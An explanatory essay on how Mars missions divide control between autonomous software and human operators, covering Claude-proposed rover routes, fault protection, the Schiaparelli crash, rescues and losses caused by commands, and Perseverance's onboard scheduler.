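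The engineers gave Claude data and lessons from their years of driving the rover. To plan the route, Claude identified bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples from the orbiting HiRISE camera's high-resolution pictures and slope data from digital elevation models. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* says that Claude built a path from ten-metre segments, then criticised its own waypoints and revised them. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format that engineers had developed for the Spirit and Opportunity rovers.

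The engineers ran these commands through their everyday simulation, a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. According to JPL, this ensured that the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic adds that the simulation checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the way. Even checking this many variables reveals little about hazards missing from the map.

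The rover drivers found such a gap themselves where the route passed through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Ground-level pictures, which Claude hadn't seen, showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital view, so the drivers divided the route more finely there. Anthropic calls the changes minor. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* shows that on 10 December the drivers also planned the first short stretch, using the rover's pictures of the ground ahead.

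These details conflict with a caption in JPL's release, which says the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners". The release also says that Claude used the same imagery that human planners rely on, but Claude never saw the ground-level pictures. The caption may refer only to Claude's first draft, but it is wrong as a description of what the rover received.

AutoNav could still choose the rover's path between waypoints, as long as it stayed inside the keep-in zones. If Claude had overlooked a boulder, AutoNav might well have steered around it, so the safe arrival doesn't prove that every waypoint was sound. Claude wasn't autonomous in the sense that AutoNav is, because people approved its proposal before the rover moved.

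Two successful drives are a very small sample. Even if they were independent trials of the whole process, the true failure rate could be as high as about 78 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Nobody thinks the rate is near that high, but that confidence comes from the simulation, the drivers' review and AutoNav's long record, and the two drives add little to it.

The engineers estimate that Claude will halve route-planning time. Anthropic, which has an interest in the result, published this estimate, while JPL's release gives no figure. Buntz (2026) repeats the estimate in *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars* without supporting measurements.

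The time saved could also weaken the review. Anthropic expects operators to spend less time on manual planning and on training. Drivers learn to distrust a patch of ripples by planning routes, so people who plan fewer routes may become worse at judging those planned by someone else. In the waiting rule, h would go up, and r probably would too.

The drivers changed the route on these two drives, so they didn't defer to Claude. They also had better pictures than Claude did. If the engineers give Claude the ground-level images next time, its routes should improve, but the drivers will have less independent information to check those routes against.

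Longer drives would take more work to check. A kilometre-long drive would have about 100 ten-metre segments, four times as many as the drive of 10 December. Verma (2026) wrote this October in *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* that the team was still exploring the use of generative AI to propose how AutoNav should get through the many legs of a long route.

Before relying on such proposals every day, the team could measure how readily drivers defer to them. Airport security staff rarely see real weapons, so some scanners insert images of fake ones and record how many the staff miss. Rover engineers could similarly put known faults into some of the proposed routes before the review and remove them before transmission. The share of faults that the drivers missed would show how much protection their approval gives.

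## What does the machine do when something goes wrong and nobody can be asked?

Rover drivers can check a route before sending it, but they can't respond in time to a short circuit or an overheating motor. Engineers prepare for such cases with fault protection, onboard software that detects trouble and starts a preset response.

How much autonomy a spacecraft needs depends on what *Spacecraft Dormancy Autonomy Analysis for a Crewed Martian Mission* (Badger, 2018) calls "time to criticality", the time between the first sign of a problem and the moment it critically affects operations if no person steps in. If the mission team needs longer than that to notice the problem and send a remedy, the spacecraft has to respond on its own. *Fault Protection* (1995), a guide to JPL's practice, assigns a fault to software if it needs action within two weeks of detection or if people couldn't practically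 respond. People handle all other faults, and they diagnose the cause in every case.

### From a reading to safe mode

Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* describes a mechanism common to most of the laboratory's missions. A program called a monitor compares a measurement, such as a voltage, with a threshold chosen by engineers. Many monitors also have a persistence filter, which counts consecutive bad readings so that a momentary glitch doesn't trigger anything. For example, if the threshold were 26 volts and the required count were five, four low readings followed by a normal one would have no effect. A fifth low reading in a row would make the monitor request a response, which is a stored set of commands.

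Where possible, the software tries mild responses before severe ones. It may switch a faulty device off or replace it with a spare. JPL's guide calls for a second, independent detection before any severe response, such as an irreversible hardware change, that a bad sensor could trigger by mistake. According to Benowitz's *The Curiosity Mars Rover's Fault Protection Engine*, the rover has over 1,000 monitors but only 39 responses, so many different symptoms lead to the same few actions.

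The most general response is safe mode. JPL's *Orbiter Puts Itself Into Precautionary Mode* (2009) describes it as a precaution the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter takes when it detects a condition for which it has no more specific response. The software cancels the current plan, turns off non-essential equipment and leaves the spacecraft with enough power, a stable temperature and a radio link to Earth. If these aims conflict, protecting the hardware comes first, then receiving commands, then sending data. The spacecraft should be able to stay in safe mode for at least two weeks.

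Safe mode often protects a spacecraft from its own team's mistakes. *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight* (Morgan, 2011) lists six safe-mode entries on Cassini, which orbited Saturn. Operator errors caused two, an oversensitive software setting caused one, cosmic rays caused two, and a misaligned star sensor caused one.

A spacecraft that can no longer receive commands would otherwise wait in safe mode forever, so engineers add a command-loss timer. It counts down from a preset value, usually several days, and every command from Earth resets it. If it reaches zero, the software treats the silence as a fault on the spacecraft and tries to restore contact. Cassini's software would first put the spacecraft in safe mode and wait 15 hours for a command. It would then swap the radio units for spares, pausing five to seven hours for the team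 to try each new arrangement. After about five days and 20 hours, it would switch to the backup computer and repeat the cycle until a command got through.

The timer runs out whether the receiver is broken or the mission team has sent nothing. The team has to lengthen the timer's setting before any planned silence that would outlast it, such as when the Sun blocks the link, or the spacecraft will start swapping hardware that works.

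Only people can return the spacecraft to normal work. JPL's guide says the software should not restart an ordinary plan that a fault response has cancelled, and it makes ground control, rather than a named official, responsible for restoring normal operations. On Cassini, specialists followed a written procedure to check the spacecraft's state, find out which response had run, work out the cause and reactivate the plan.

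A spacecraft loses working time when it enters safe mode. JPL's *Preventive Care Continues; Science on Hold* (2009) reports that the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter's observations stopped while engineers studied four safe-mode events from that year. Cassini's team originally allowed two weeks for recovery, but this was too long once the spacecraft reached Saturn, where it needed three course corrections on each orbit. Safe mode had cut its transmissions to 5 bits a second, so the team added a response that raised the rate to 1,896 bits a second after an hour.

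### When stopping is the danger

A spacecraft that stops its engine while arriving at Mars may fly past the planet, and one that halts its landing sequence will crash. JPL's guide reverses the usual priorities for such critical events. Fault protection must make sure that the spacecraft completes the event on time, and putting it in a safe state comes second. Engineers may disable some monitors so that a false alarm doesn't interrupt the event. If a fault response must interrupt a critical sequence, the software resumes it without waiting for permission.

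A badly chosen threshold can turn a normal event into an emergency. *Preliminary Report on Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events* (Hayden and Tumer, 2005) describes what happened when NASA's NEAR spacecraft fired its engine to reach orbit around the asteroid Eros. The limit on sideways acceleration was too low for the spacecraft's design, so the normal jolt of the engine starting exceeded it and the software aborted the burn. Because the abort script lacked a command, the spacecraft then tumbled and fired its thrusters thousands of times.

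A false signal also probably destroyed NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999. As its legs unfolded, a sensor registered a touchdown, and the software shut off the engine about 40 metres above the ground. Hayden and Tumer point out that checking the altitude could have prevented this.

A backup computer helps during a landing only if it can take over almost at once. According to Tech Briefs, Curiosity's backup computer ran a program called Second Chance, which tracked the main computer's progress through the landing and could take control.

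### How Perseverance chose its landing point

Jezero Crater has cliffs, rocks and dune fields that a rover could not escape from, and NASA had considered it too hazardous for earlier missions. Perseverance could land there because terrain-relative navigation worked out the spacecraft's position by comparing pictures of the ground with a stored map. Before launch, people used images from orbit to identify the hazards and mark them on the map.

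On 18 February 2021, after the heat shield fell away, a camera photographed the ground below. The Lander Vision System matched landmarks in these pictures to the map. It combined the matches with readings from an inertial measurement unit, which senses rotation and acceleration, to estimate the spacecraft's position. A second program, Safe Target Selection, picked the safest point the spacecraft still had enough fuel to reach, and the engines steered it there.

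*Mars 2020 Lander Vision System Flight Performance* (Zheng, Shamah and colleagues, 2022) reports that the rover landed 5 metres from the chosen point, compared with a requirement of 60 metres. This is good evidence that the spacecraft could find its position and steer, though it comes from a single landing. It is weaker evidence that the hazard map was right, because the rover could have landed just as accurately in a boulder field that the map showed as smooth ground.

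JPL (2021) said the new system "does no harm" to the landing design inherited from Curiosity, because the spacecraft could still land if the system failed. But it would then have needed luck to avoid the hazards at Jezero, and the engineer Andrew Johnson said in JPL's *Tricky Terrain* that hitting one "could be catastrophic to the whole mission".

Since no one could correct the choice during the descent, people had to examine the system beforehand. NASA reports that the team flew it on a helicopter over Mars-like terrain, tested the flight hardware and simulated thousands of landings.

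### How Schiaparelli computed that it was underground

The European Space Agency built the Schiaparelli lander to test landing technology for a later mission. It reached Mars on 19 October 2016 and crashed five minutes and six seconds after detecting the atmosphere. A signal takes longer than that to travel between Mars and Earth and back, even when the planets are closest.

Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *ExoMars 2016*, the report of the official inquiry, reconstructs the sequence:

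| Time (UTC) | What happened | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | The lander released its parachute at about twice the speed of sound | Deceleration had reached the planned level |
| Just over a second later | The lander swung faster than its IMU could measure | The parachute's pull fluctuated as it filled |
| 14:46:19 | The radar switched on and measured the distance to the ground correctly | The software was following its timed sequence |
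| 14:46:46 | The software began to use the radar data, although they had disagreed with the IMU for over five seconds | Landing without the radar was impossible |
| 14:46:49 | The lander dropped its parachute and back shell | The computed altitude was below the limit for doing so |
| 14:46:51 | The thrusters fired | This was the next step after dropping the parachute |
| 14:46:54 | The thrusters stopped about 3.7 kilometres up | The computed energy was below the cut-off |
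| 14:47:28 | The lander hit the ground at about 150 metres a second | It had been in free fall |

The error began with the lander's orientation. When rotation exceeds the IMU's range, the IMU raises a "saturation flag". While the flag was up, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the maximum measurable rate, though it was swinging back and forth. The angle equals the rate multiplied by the time, so a longer flag produces a larger error. The team believed that the flag lasted 15 milliseconds, which would add about 2 degrees at an illustrative rate of 150 degrees a second. The actual error was about 165 degrees, which would take 1.1 seconds to build up at the same rate. The software therefore treated an upright lander as almost upside down.

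It then used this false orientation to calculate the altitude. A radar measures distance along its own line of sight, so the software converts that distance, d, into altitude, h, using the angle θ between this line and the vertical:

h = d × cos θ

When a lander is upright, its tilt θ is close to zero and its altitude h almost equals the distance d. At 165 degrees the cosine is about −0.97, so a distance of 3.7 kilometres becomes an altitude of roughly −3.6 kilometres. BBC News' *Schiaparelli* put the false altitude at several metres below ground, but the inquiry's account implies it was kilometres below.

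The negative altitude also shut off the thrusters, because the software stopped them when the lander's energy, computed from altitude and vertical speed, fell below a limit. With Martian gravity at about 3.7 metres per second squared, an altitude of −3,600 metres contributes about −13,300 joules per kilogram. Even a speed of 150 metres a second would add only 11,250, leaving a negative total. The lander therefore met the condition for stopping immediately, but the software couldn't switch the thrusters off until they had run for three seconds. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, they should have run for 30 seconds.

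Schiaparelli's software had no check to reject a negative altitude or a fall of several kilometres within a second. The radar echoes showed that the lander could not be upside down. The inquiry board believed that Schiaparelli might still have landed safely with such checks and a fallback, such as using the radar to work out its orientation.

### Oversight before launch

Schiaparelli's software did roughly what its designers had specified, so decisions people had made years earlier destroyed the lander. Tolker-Nielsen reports that when the IMU was delivered, nobody measured how long its saturation flag lasted, and nobody tested its saturation behaviour afterwards. The designers' simulations had produced rotation rates above 150 degrees a second, but the designers didn't study the worst case. They also assumed that any disagreement between the radar and the IMU would be the radar's fault.

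The tracing condition of meaningful human control requires someone to understand what a system can do. The team knew that the flag existed but not how it behaved. An approval based on the 15-millisecond figure could therefore show who was answerable without giving that person real control.

Engineers also have to decide which mistakes to risk. Suppose a touchdown sensor gives a false signal in 1 of every 100 landings and misses a real touchdown equally often. If the software requires two independent sensors to agree before it stops the engine, the chance of a false signal drops to 1 in 10,000, but the chance of missing a real touchdown rises to about 2 in 100. Requiring agreement is worthwhile if stopping the engine high above the ground would destroy the lander and stopping it slightly late would do little harm. These figures hold only if the sensors fail independently. Schiaparelli calculated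 its altitude from radar readings and the orientation estimated by its inertial measurement unit, so an error in that unit made the altitude wrong too.

Design review is especially important because JPL's guide doesn't usually require fault protection to cover design errors. According to Hayden and Tumer, JPL teams hold a readiness review before a critical event, early enough to correct problems. They list what could go wrong, test the commands under normal and abnormal conditions, and have people from outside the team review them. The operations team's manager then approves the commands and any waivers of flight rules.

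Outside reviewers could have helped Schiaparelli, because NASA's experience with supersonic parachutes suggested that such violent swinging was to be expected. The inquiry concluded that the lander would probably have survived if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, but that the other weaknesses would then probably have gone unnoticed.

A reviewer also needs enough authority to delay a launch. The Schiaparelli project was short of money and dropped its duplicate electronics, and the inquiry found that schedule pressure then allowed shortcuts in fault handling. Launch opportunities for Mars come only every 26 months, so a reviewer who requests one more test in the final weeks may delay the mission by more than two years.

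## Has human intervention made Mars missions safer?

Human intervention has a mixed safety record on Mars missions. Engineers can correct design mistakes that reviewers missed before launch, even after a spacecraft reaches Mars. In 2004, people on Earth rescued the Spirit rover from a fault that its own software could not fix. But commands from Earth also contributed to the loss of the Viking 1 lander in 1982 and the Mars Global Surveyor orbiter in 2006, and both spacecraft were working when the commands went out.

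### How Spirit's team stopped the restarts

Spirit landed on 4 January 2004. On the morning of 21 January, its 18th sol, its signal dropped out 14 minutes early. Reeves, the mission's head of flight software, and Neilson, its head of fault protection, describe what followed in *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*.

The team first blamed bad weather at the ground station in Australia. It then commanded the rover to send a "beep", a short signal without data. The beep arrived on time, which proved that the rover could still receive commands. But no data came that afternoon through either of the rover's two radio systems. One of them doesn't need a pointed antenna, so a pointing error couldn't explain both failures.

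On sol 19 an orbiter picked up 140 seconds of signal from Spirit with no data in it. Later the rover responded to a command sent at the very slow rate that its fault protection sets after a serious fault. The first useful telemetry arrived on sol 20 and showed that the software had restarted many times. The batteries were lower and the electronics warmer than predicted, so the rover had probably stayed awake all night. The team ordered it to shut down, then commanded a beep 50 minutes later to check that it had. The rover sent the beep, which meant it was still awake.

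After each failed start, the software waited before trying again. It paused for 15 minutes, another 15 and then an hour, and repeated the pattern. The designers had added these pauses so that people could step in. Signals took roughly ten minutes each way at the time, so a command sent in reply to a signal from the start of a 15-minute pause would arrive after the next restart. The one-hour pause left enough time. One session on sol 20 ran to its full length because it fell within a one-hour pause.

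The team now suspected the flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. For more than two and a half hours on the morning of sol 21, the team repeatedly sent a command for "crippled mode", which makes the software start with a small temporary file store instead of the flash memory. The batteries had run so low overnight that a protective circuit had disconnected them, and the rover was off until sunlight woke it. The team then ordered a restart, and the cycle stopped. They told the rover to shut down for 24 hours, commanded another beep and this time heard nothing.

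Crippled mode lasted only until the electronics lost power, so the team had to resend the command every sol but could also undo it easily. Over the next 11 sols, engineers looked for the cause and tested their commands on a replica of the rover's systems on Earth. On sol 32 they copied the flight software into working memory as a precaution, then erased the flash memory a small piece at a time. After each piece, the rover checked that both stored copies of the software were intact, and it would have stopped if either was damaged. Spirit resumed normal science the next sol and worked until 2010.

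The fault began in a commercial file program, which kept a record in working memory of every file, including deleted ones. A wrong setting let this record grow until the memory ran out. A second wrong setting then froze the task that was saving a file instead of only reporting a failure. A monitor detected the frozen task and restarted the computer. Restarting is a sensible response to a temporary fault, but it could not fix this one because the computer rebuilt the same oversized record.

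People had missed earlier chances to prevent the problem. Some developers knew the record could expand and planned a study of how much, but never finished it. Telemetry from one of the mission's rehearsals showed the free memory shrinking, but nobody analysed it. Reeves and Neilson mainly blame the schedule, which allowed three years from concept to launch.

Automatic protection also helped save the rover. The battery circuit stopped the batteries from draining completely, and Spirit kept trying to transmit at set times, which gave the team clues even when no data arrived.

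### A small fix for Ingenuity

The helicopter Ingenuity had a milder problem on 9 April 2021, shortly before its first flight. During a ground test of its rotors, a watchdog timer (a program that stops a sequence when a step takes too long) ended the test as the flight computer was switching to flight mode. The helicopter remained safe.

The team prepared two solutions. It could replace the flight control software or add a few commands to adjust the timing of the switch. It chose the added commands after testing them, although it expected them to work only about 85 per cent of the time. If they failed, the helicopter would stay where it was. Ingenuity flew on 19 April. The same problem kept it on the ground on 29 April, but it flew the next day.

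### How a battery repair silenced Viking 1

Viking 1 landed in July 1976 and worked largely automatically from March 1979. One of its two receivers had failed, and the other worked only through the lander's main antenna. The lander could therefore receive commands and transmit only while a stored program kept that antenna pointed at Earth.

The Viking 1 team had a good reason to intervene in 1982. By January, three of the lander's four batteries had lost much of their capacity, and in August a group of experts recommended a new way of charging them. A ground station in Australia sent the new instructions on 19 November, and the lander's next transmission never arrived.

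The team declared an emergency the next day. Mudgway (1983) reports in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* that the team first assumed a low-voltage switch had tripped. Within a week, it discovered that the battery instructions had overwritten the data that pointed the antenna. Engineers used an old simulation of the lander to work out where the antenna was now pointing. Mudgway doesn't mention whether anyone had run the battery instructions through the simulation before 19 November.

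The team raised the transmitter's power from the usual 10 kilowatts to 80, hoping that a stronger signal would be received even through a badly pointed antenna. But on 9 December the team found that it had made another mistake, leaving a required opening sequence out of three sets of commands. Two days later, because of transmitter failures, the team could send only 36 of 60 planned commands.

Station staff loaded up to 24 commands at a time by hand, at two minutes each. A revised plan needed at least 30 commands every 20 minutes, so engineers wrote software to send them automatically. One session in February 1983 transmitted 312 commands without a transmitter failure. The lander remained silent, and the team gave up its search in March. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) announced that engineers would still listen on 5 May for an automatic transmission.

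The team had prepared for a loss of contact. In January 1982 it had loaded a program that would start a transmission if about eight weeks passed without a command from Earth. This was a sensible precaution against a failed receiver, but it relied on the same antenna data, so the November error probably disabled it too.

Nobody confirmed that the antenna error alone caused the silence. The engineers considered other failures, and later commands should have turned the antenna back towards Earth if the lander received them. But the lander fell silent right after the upload, which the overwritten data would explain.

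### How a needless correction doomed Mars Global Surveyor

NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), an internal review board's preliminary report, traces the orbiter's loss to an unnecessary correction.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2005 | The team updated a stored antenna direction on two redundant control systems at different times, and entered it with slightly different precision |
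| June 2006 | The team tried to make the two copies match but wrote the correction to the wrong memory addresses. This switched off the limits on how far the solar panels could turn, and corrupted the direction in which the antenna would point in an emergency |
| 2 November 2006 | A routine command drove one panel against its mechanical stop. The software registered a stuck panel and put the orbiter into an emergency mode |
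| About two hours later | Ground stations looked for the next scheduled signal and found none |
| Within about 12 hours | Both batteries probably ran down |
| 28 January 2007 | NASA ended the recovery effort |

The emergency mode turned the orbiter so that one battery faced the Sun. That battery overheated, and the power software treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and stopped charging it. The other battery could not power the whole spacecraft. Meanwhile, the corrupted setting pointed the antenna away from Earth, so the team could not find out what was wrong.

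During the last contact on 2 November, the orbiter reported numerous alarms but nothing that suggested immediate danger. The operations team called in specialists at once and later sent commands repeatedly. By then the team had at most half a day to save the orbiter and no telemetry to explain the fault.

The original difference between the two copies was too small to matter. The board found that the team had followed its procedures, but that the procedures were not thorough enough to catch the errors. It also found the fault protection inadequate, because the software had put the orbiter in a position that was unsafe for a battery. NASA had cut the mission's budget and staff over the years, as it often does with long missions. The board found no direct evidence that the cuts caused the loss, but thought such cuts can increase risk.

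Without the June error, the November command would probably have done no harm. If the emergency mode had kept the batteries cool, the team might have had time to find the error. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2007), an entry in the database the agency keeps for other missions, describes the June upload as a "routine memory load command".

### What NASA knows about MAVEN

NASA's MAVEN orbiter, which studied the Martian atmosphere and relayed data from the rovers, passed behind Mars on 6 December 2025. Its telemetry had shown every system working normally. When the orbiter should have reappeared about 30 minutes later, ground stations detected no signal.

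Engineers found a fragment of telemetry in recordings from the ground stations, which showed that MAVEN had emerged in safe mode, spinning unusually fast. *'Best. Mars. Mission. Ever.' Scientists hail MAVEN's legacy* gives the rate as roughly 2.7 revolutions a minute. The data also suggested that MAVEN's orbit had changed. According to Scientific American, the Curiosity rover looked for the orbiter from the surface on two days in mid-December and did not find it.

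The team tried to reach MAVEN through NASA's Deep Space Network and the Green Bank radio telescope, as Shah (2026), in *NASA ends MAVEN Mars orbiter mission after December communication failure*, reports. It also sent commands to reboot the computers. By January NASA considered recovery "very unlikely", according to Stahl (2026), in *NASA has lost a spacecraft around Mars. Is MAVEN gone for good?*

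NASA (2026) set up a review board in mid-February. In June it announced the board's preliminary conclusion that the orbiter's spin had caused its batteries to drain, which cut power to the radio and made the orbiter unrecoverable. The board had not yet found the root cause and was due to deliver its final report later in 2026.

MAVEN is not yet evidence for or against human control. NASA has not blamed a command from Earth or identified a faulty automatic response. If the batteries drained within hours, the reboot commands probably reached a spacecraft that could no longer act on them.

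### Time, stability and testing

| Case | Time available | State of the machine | Had people tested the command? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spirit | Days, with the batteries draining | Restarting repeatedly | The rescue command was built in; the team tested later steps on a replica | Recovered |
| Ingenuity | No fixed deadline | Safe on the ground | Yes | Flew |
| Viking 1, battery change | Months | Working, with weak batteries | No test on record | Lost |
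| Mars Global Surveyor, June correction | No deadline | Working | The checks missed the wrong addresses | Lost five months later |
| MAVEN | Probably hours | Spinning in safe mode | Unknown | Lost |

The harmful commands all went to working machines, where nobody was looking for danger. Lack of time doesn't explain the two commands that went wrong. Viking's team had almost three months between the experts' review and the upload, and Mars Global Surveyor could have kept flying indefinitely with the trivial mismatch. Spirit's team had much less time and succeeded.

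After a fault, the time operators have to respond depends heavily on whether the machine is stable. A parked helicopter can wait for days. An orbiter that loses its orientation may not be able to charge its batteries, and Mars Global Surveyor's batteries lasted half a day at most. The Spirit rover was in between because its battery circuit shut it down before the damage became permanent.

In both losses linked to commands, the mistake also damaged the radio link. The team could have corrected Viking 1's wrong battery setting the following week if the antenna had still pointed at Earth. Spirit's fault disrupted its transmissions, but the rover could still receive commands through an antenna that didn't need pointing. An error that cuts off contact is especially dangerous because people can no longer correct anything else.

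### What five cases cannot show

Routine successes rarely get their own reports, so the two rescues and two losses involving commands do not show that intervention is as likely to destroy a spacecraft as to save it.

Mudgway provides a rare count of human interventions on Viking 1 that did not end in disaster. Between August 1980 and October 1982, the lander returned good telemetry in 65 of 72 scheduled sessions, and operators normally had to send commands to start each one. In October 1981 someone sent a wrong command, and the mission lost only that session. In September 1982 the team sent battery commands during a session that went well. An analyst who studied only the November 1982 disaster would miss all of these interventions.

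The machines' routine successes are even harder to count, because fault protection may switch off a failing device without anyone writing a paper about it. Nobody can tell how many of those faults would have been fatal.

Researchers also cannot rerun a mission to see what would have happened without human intervention. Viking 1's batteries might have failed within a few months without the new instructions. Spirit's battery circuit might have kept the rover alive for many more nights, but the rover would have continued to restart each morning. Spirit is the strongest case for human control because it almost certainly needed some kind of intervention.

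What we know also depends on who writes the reports. Reeves and Neilson wrote about a rescue they had helped carry out, although they are frank about the team's mistakes. A review board looks for errors after a loss, so it is likely to find weak procedures that might also exist on missions that never failed.

### A sequence for intervening

Before following any procedure, the team should ask whether it needs to intervene at all. Suppose that a spacecraft has a probability q of failing if people leave it alone, and r if they successfully correct it. Let e be the probability that sending the correction destroys it. The correction lowers the overall risk only if

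e + (1 − e) × r < q.

If new charging instructions would cut a lander's risk of failure from 30 to 20 per cent (invented figures), they are worth sending as long as the chance of a fatal mistake in sending them is below 12.5 per cent. Mars Global Surveyor had mismatched copies of its settings, but leaving them alone was practically as safe as correcting them successfully, so even a tiny chance of a fatal mistake was too high.

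If the correction is worth making, the cases support five steps:

1. Stabilise the spacecraft's power and its radio link. Spirit's team tried to shut the rover down to save its batteries before it knew the cause of the fault. Mars Global Surveyor's emergency mode overheated a battery, so the team also needs to check that the supposedly safe state is safe.
2. Diagnose the fault from telemetry, using small requests that can rule out an explanation. Spirit's beeps did this with hardly any data, and a missing beep could be as informative as one that arrived.
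3. Test the command on a replica whose memory matches the spacecraft's. Spirit's replica held fewer files than the rover during rehearsals, which is one reason the fault didn't appear there. For a change to memory, the test should show which data the command will overwrite.
4. Send the smallest command that might work, preferably one that is easy to reverse. Crippled mode disappeared when the power went off, and Ingenuity's extra commands left its flight software unchanged.
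5. Keep a way back that doesn't depend on anything the command changes. Viking 1's automatic transmission failed this requirement. The team should also read the changed memory back before the spacecraft needs it. A full readout had revealed the harmless mismatch on Mars Global Surveyor, and another one after June 2006 could have revealed the dangerous error months before November.

These steps come from the few cases they are meant to explain, so those cases can't also prove that the steps work. The steps also take time, and a team that followed them by testing a command for two days would lose a spacecraft with 12 hours of battery power.

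The best answer to that problem is to prepare emergency commands in advance. The idea for crippled mode came from an earlier mission, Mars Pathfinder, and Reeves and Neilson write that without crippled mode the rover mission "may well have been lost". In April 2004 the team updated the software so that the rovers would enter crippled mode automatically after repeated restarts.

The same update left out what Reeves and Neilson consider the correct repair, a fixed limit on the memory that the file program could use. The limit was simple to add, but it might have exposed unexplored behaviour, and thorough testing would have delayed other improvements to rovers with limited lifetimes. Instead, the software cleared out the records of deleted files, and the team monitored free memory from Earth, ready to stop all science and engineering work if it fell to 800 kilobytes.

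## How does a mission team decide that an autonomous system may be given control?

Spirit's engineers left out a simple repair partly because they lacked the time to test it thoroughly. Perseverance's team wanted a much larger change. For more than two years after landing, the rover followed a schedule written on Earth. Since 5 October 2023, the Onboard Planner has revised that schedule on Mars, including when the rover wakes, sleeps and warms its motors. A bad schedule could drain the battery or leave a motor too cold to run safely. The team began work on the planner in 2016, about seven years before giving it this job.

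*In OBP We Trust*, by Parjan and Gaines, explains how the old method wasted energy. Engineers sent a master sequence that fixed the time of every activity, nap and period of heating. They couldn't predict how long a drive would last or how warm the motors would be, so they added generous margins. On Curiosity, activities fell short of their predicted use by 28 per cent on average. When an activity ended early, the rover used energy staying awake with nothing to do.

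Perseverance had to get more done per sol than Curiosity, according to JPL (2024), and onboard autonomy was part of the solution. The mission therefore needed the planner to succeed, so the team's testing of it deserves close scrutiny.

### How the planner builds a schedule

People now send the rover a list of activities instead of a timetable. For each activity they set a priority, the period in which it may run and any other activities it depends on. They also set limits that apply to the whole plan, such as the lowest permitted battery charge. The planner then works through the list:

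1. It takes the activity with the highest priority that it hasn't yet considered.
2. It looks for a time that satisfies the activity's own conditions and leaves enough energy, power and equipment for everything already in the schedule.
3. If it finds one, it places the activity there, along with any heating and waking time the activity needs. If not, it leaves the activity out.
4. It moves on to the next activity, and does not go back to move one that it has already placed.

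Computer scientists call this a greedy algorithm, and it can miss good schedules. Suppose the rover is free from 10:00 to 12:00 and has two one-hour activities that can't run together. The higher-priority activity is taking pictures, which can be done at any time in that window. The other is a weather measurement that must start at 10:00. If the planner schedules the pictures at 10:00, it has to leave out the measurement, even though moving the pictures to 11:00 would make room for both. People can prevent this by giving the measurement a higher priority than the pictures, but only if they notice the clash when they write the plan.

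The planner runs again when a new plan starts, when the rover wakes, when an activity fails, or when one ends much earlier or later than expected. It also runs every hour while the rover is awake. Each run can reschedule activities, so an activity's time is fixed only within a single run. Between runs, a simpler program checks the schedule once a second. It starts the next activity early if the rover is ready, or delays it if, for example, a motor is still too cold. If the delay grows too long, the program sends the activity back to be rescheduled.

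*Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Reich and Chien, 2025), a talk by two of the planner's engineers, reports that the planner runs about 16 times a sol on average, with a range of 5 to 55. The rover acts on the resulting schedules without anyone on Earth approving them first. By contrast, when an AI model proposed routes for Perseverance in December 2025, drivers checked them before sending them to the rover.

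### Why the team chose a limited search

A program that could revise its earlier choices would find better schedules but would need more computing power than the rover can spare. Reich and Chien estimate that a modern phone has 50 times the computing power of the rover's processor, which also has to run other critical software. They aimed to keep each run under 30 seconds, with 60 seconds as the upper estimate.

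A fuller search could easily exceed that. Ten activities can be put in 3,628,800 orders, and trying them all at a hundredth of a second each would take about ten hours. A cleverer search could skip most of the orders, but engineers would find its running time harder to predict.

Even a 30-second run causes a problem, because an activity due to start now could be late by the time the new schedule is ready. The planner therefore places nothing new in a short period at the start of each schedule, called the commit window. If the planner had too little processor priority, each run would take longer, and the commit window would have to grow until the rover lost the time the planner was meant to save. Too much priority could keep other software from running. The developers gave the planner a high priority but limited how often it could run.

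They also proved that every run finishes, by showing that each part of the algorithm does a limited amount of work for a given input. An earlier design calculated when to start heating by root-finding, which improves a guess repeatedly until it is close enough. The number of repetitions can be hard to predict, so this step didn't fit the proof. The developers replaced it with a lookup table, which always takes the same time to return an answer.

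One term in their formula for the running time grows with the cube of the number of activities, so doubling the activities makes it eight times as large. Operators may send up to 100 activities in one plan, but the planner considers only some of them at a time and adds others as room becomes available.

The proof is valuable because a scheduler that never finished could leave the rover without a usable plan. It doesn't show that the schedule is good, or that the temperatures and battery readings behind it are right. Engineers could also use a fuller search than the greedy algorithm's and make sure it stops by setting a time limit. But the schedule it produced by then might depend on how busy the processor was, which would make its behaviour harder to reproduce in a test.

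The developers rejected another improvement for a similar reason. They had built a model that could predict the length of each run, which would have let the planner shorten the commit window for runs predicted to be short. Reich and Chien say the gain wasn't worth the extra code and testing, so the window on Mars has a fixed length.

### Testing a schedule that keeps changing

Engineers can simulate a fixed timetable and see roughly what the rover will do, but the planner may produce a different schedule each time a drive takes longer or the morning is colder than expected. If each of 16 planner runs in a sol had just two possible outcomes, the sol could unfold in 65,536 ways.

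Earlier teams had tested planning software for two Earth-orbiting spacecraft, EO-1 and IPEX, mainly with scenarios. They simulated an expected sequence of events, then varied the conditions. Reich and Chien judged this insufficient for Perseverance because the rover is more complex, conditions on the Martian surface vary more than those in orbit, and a rover's activities are less predictable. A scenario in which everything goes well might never trigger the faulty part of the software.

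So the team mostly tested one capability at a time, such as heating, waking or the links between activities. In one test that Parjan and Gaines describe, an engineer deliberately made activity A fail. Activity C required A to succeed, so it dropped out of the schedule as intended. D required only that C had finished or had not been scheduled, so D could still run, and so could E after it. The rover's drivers planned to link their own activities this way so that one failure would not cancel everything after it.

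Another test covered references to an activity that doesn't exist. For example, activity B may be allowed to run only when X is not in the schedule. If X isn't in the current plan or the last two, the software treats the condition as unmet and doesn't run B, although logically B should be free to run. This is cautious, because a mistyped reference will prevent an activity from running but won't let one run when it shouldn't.

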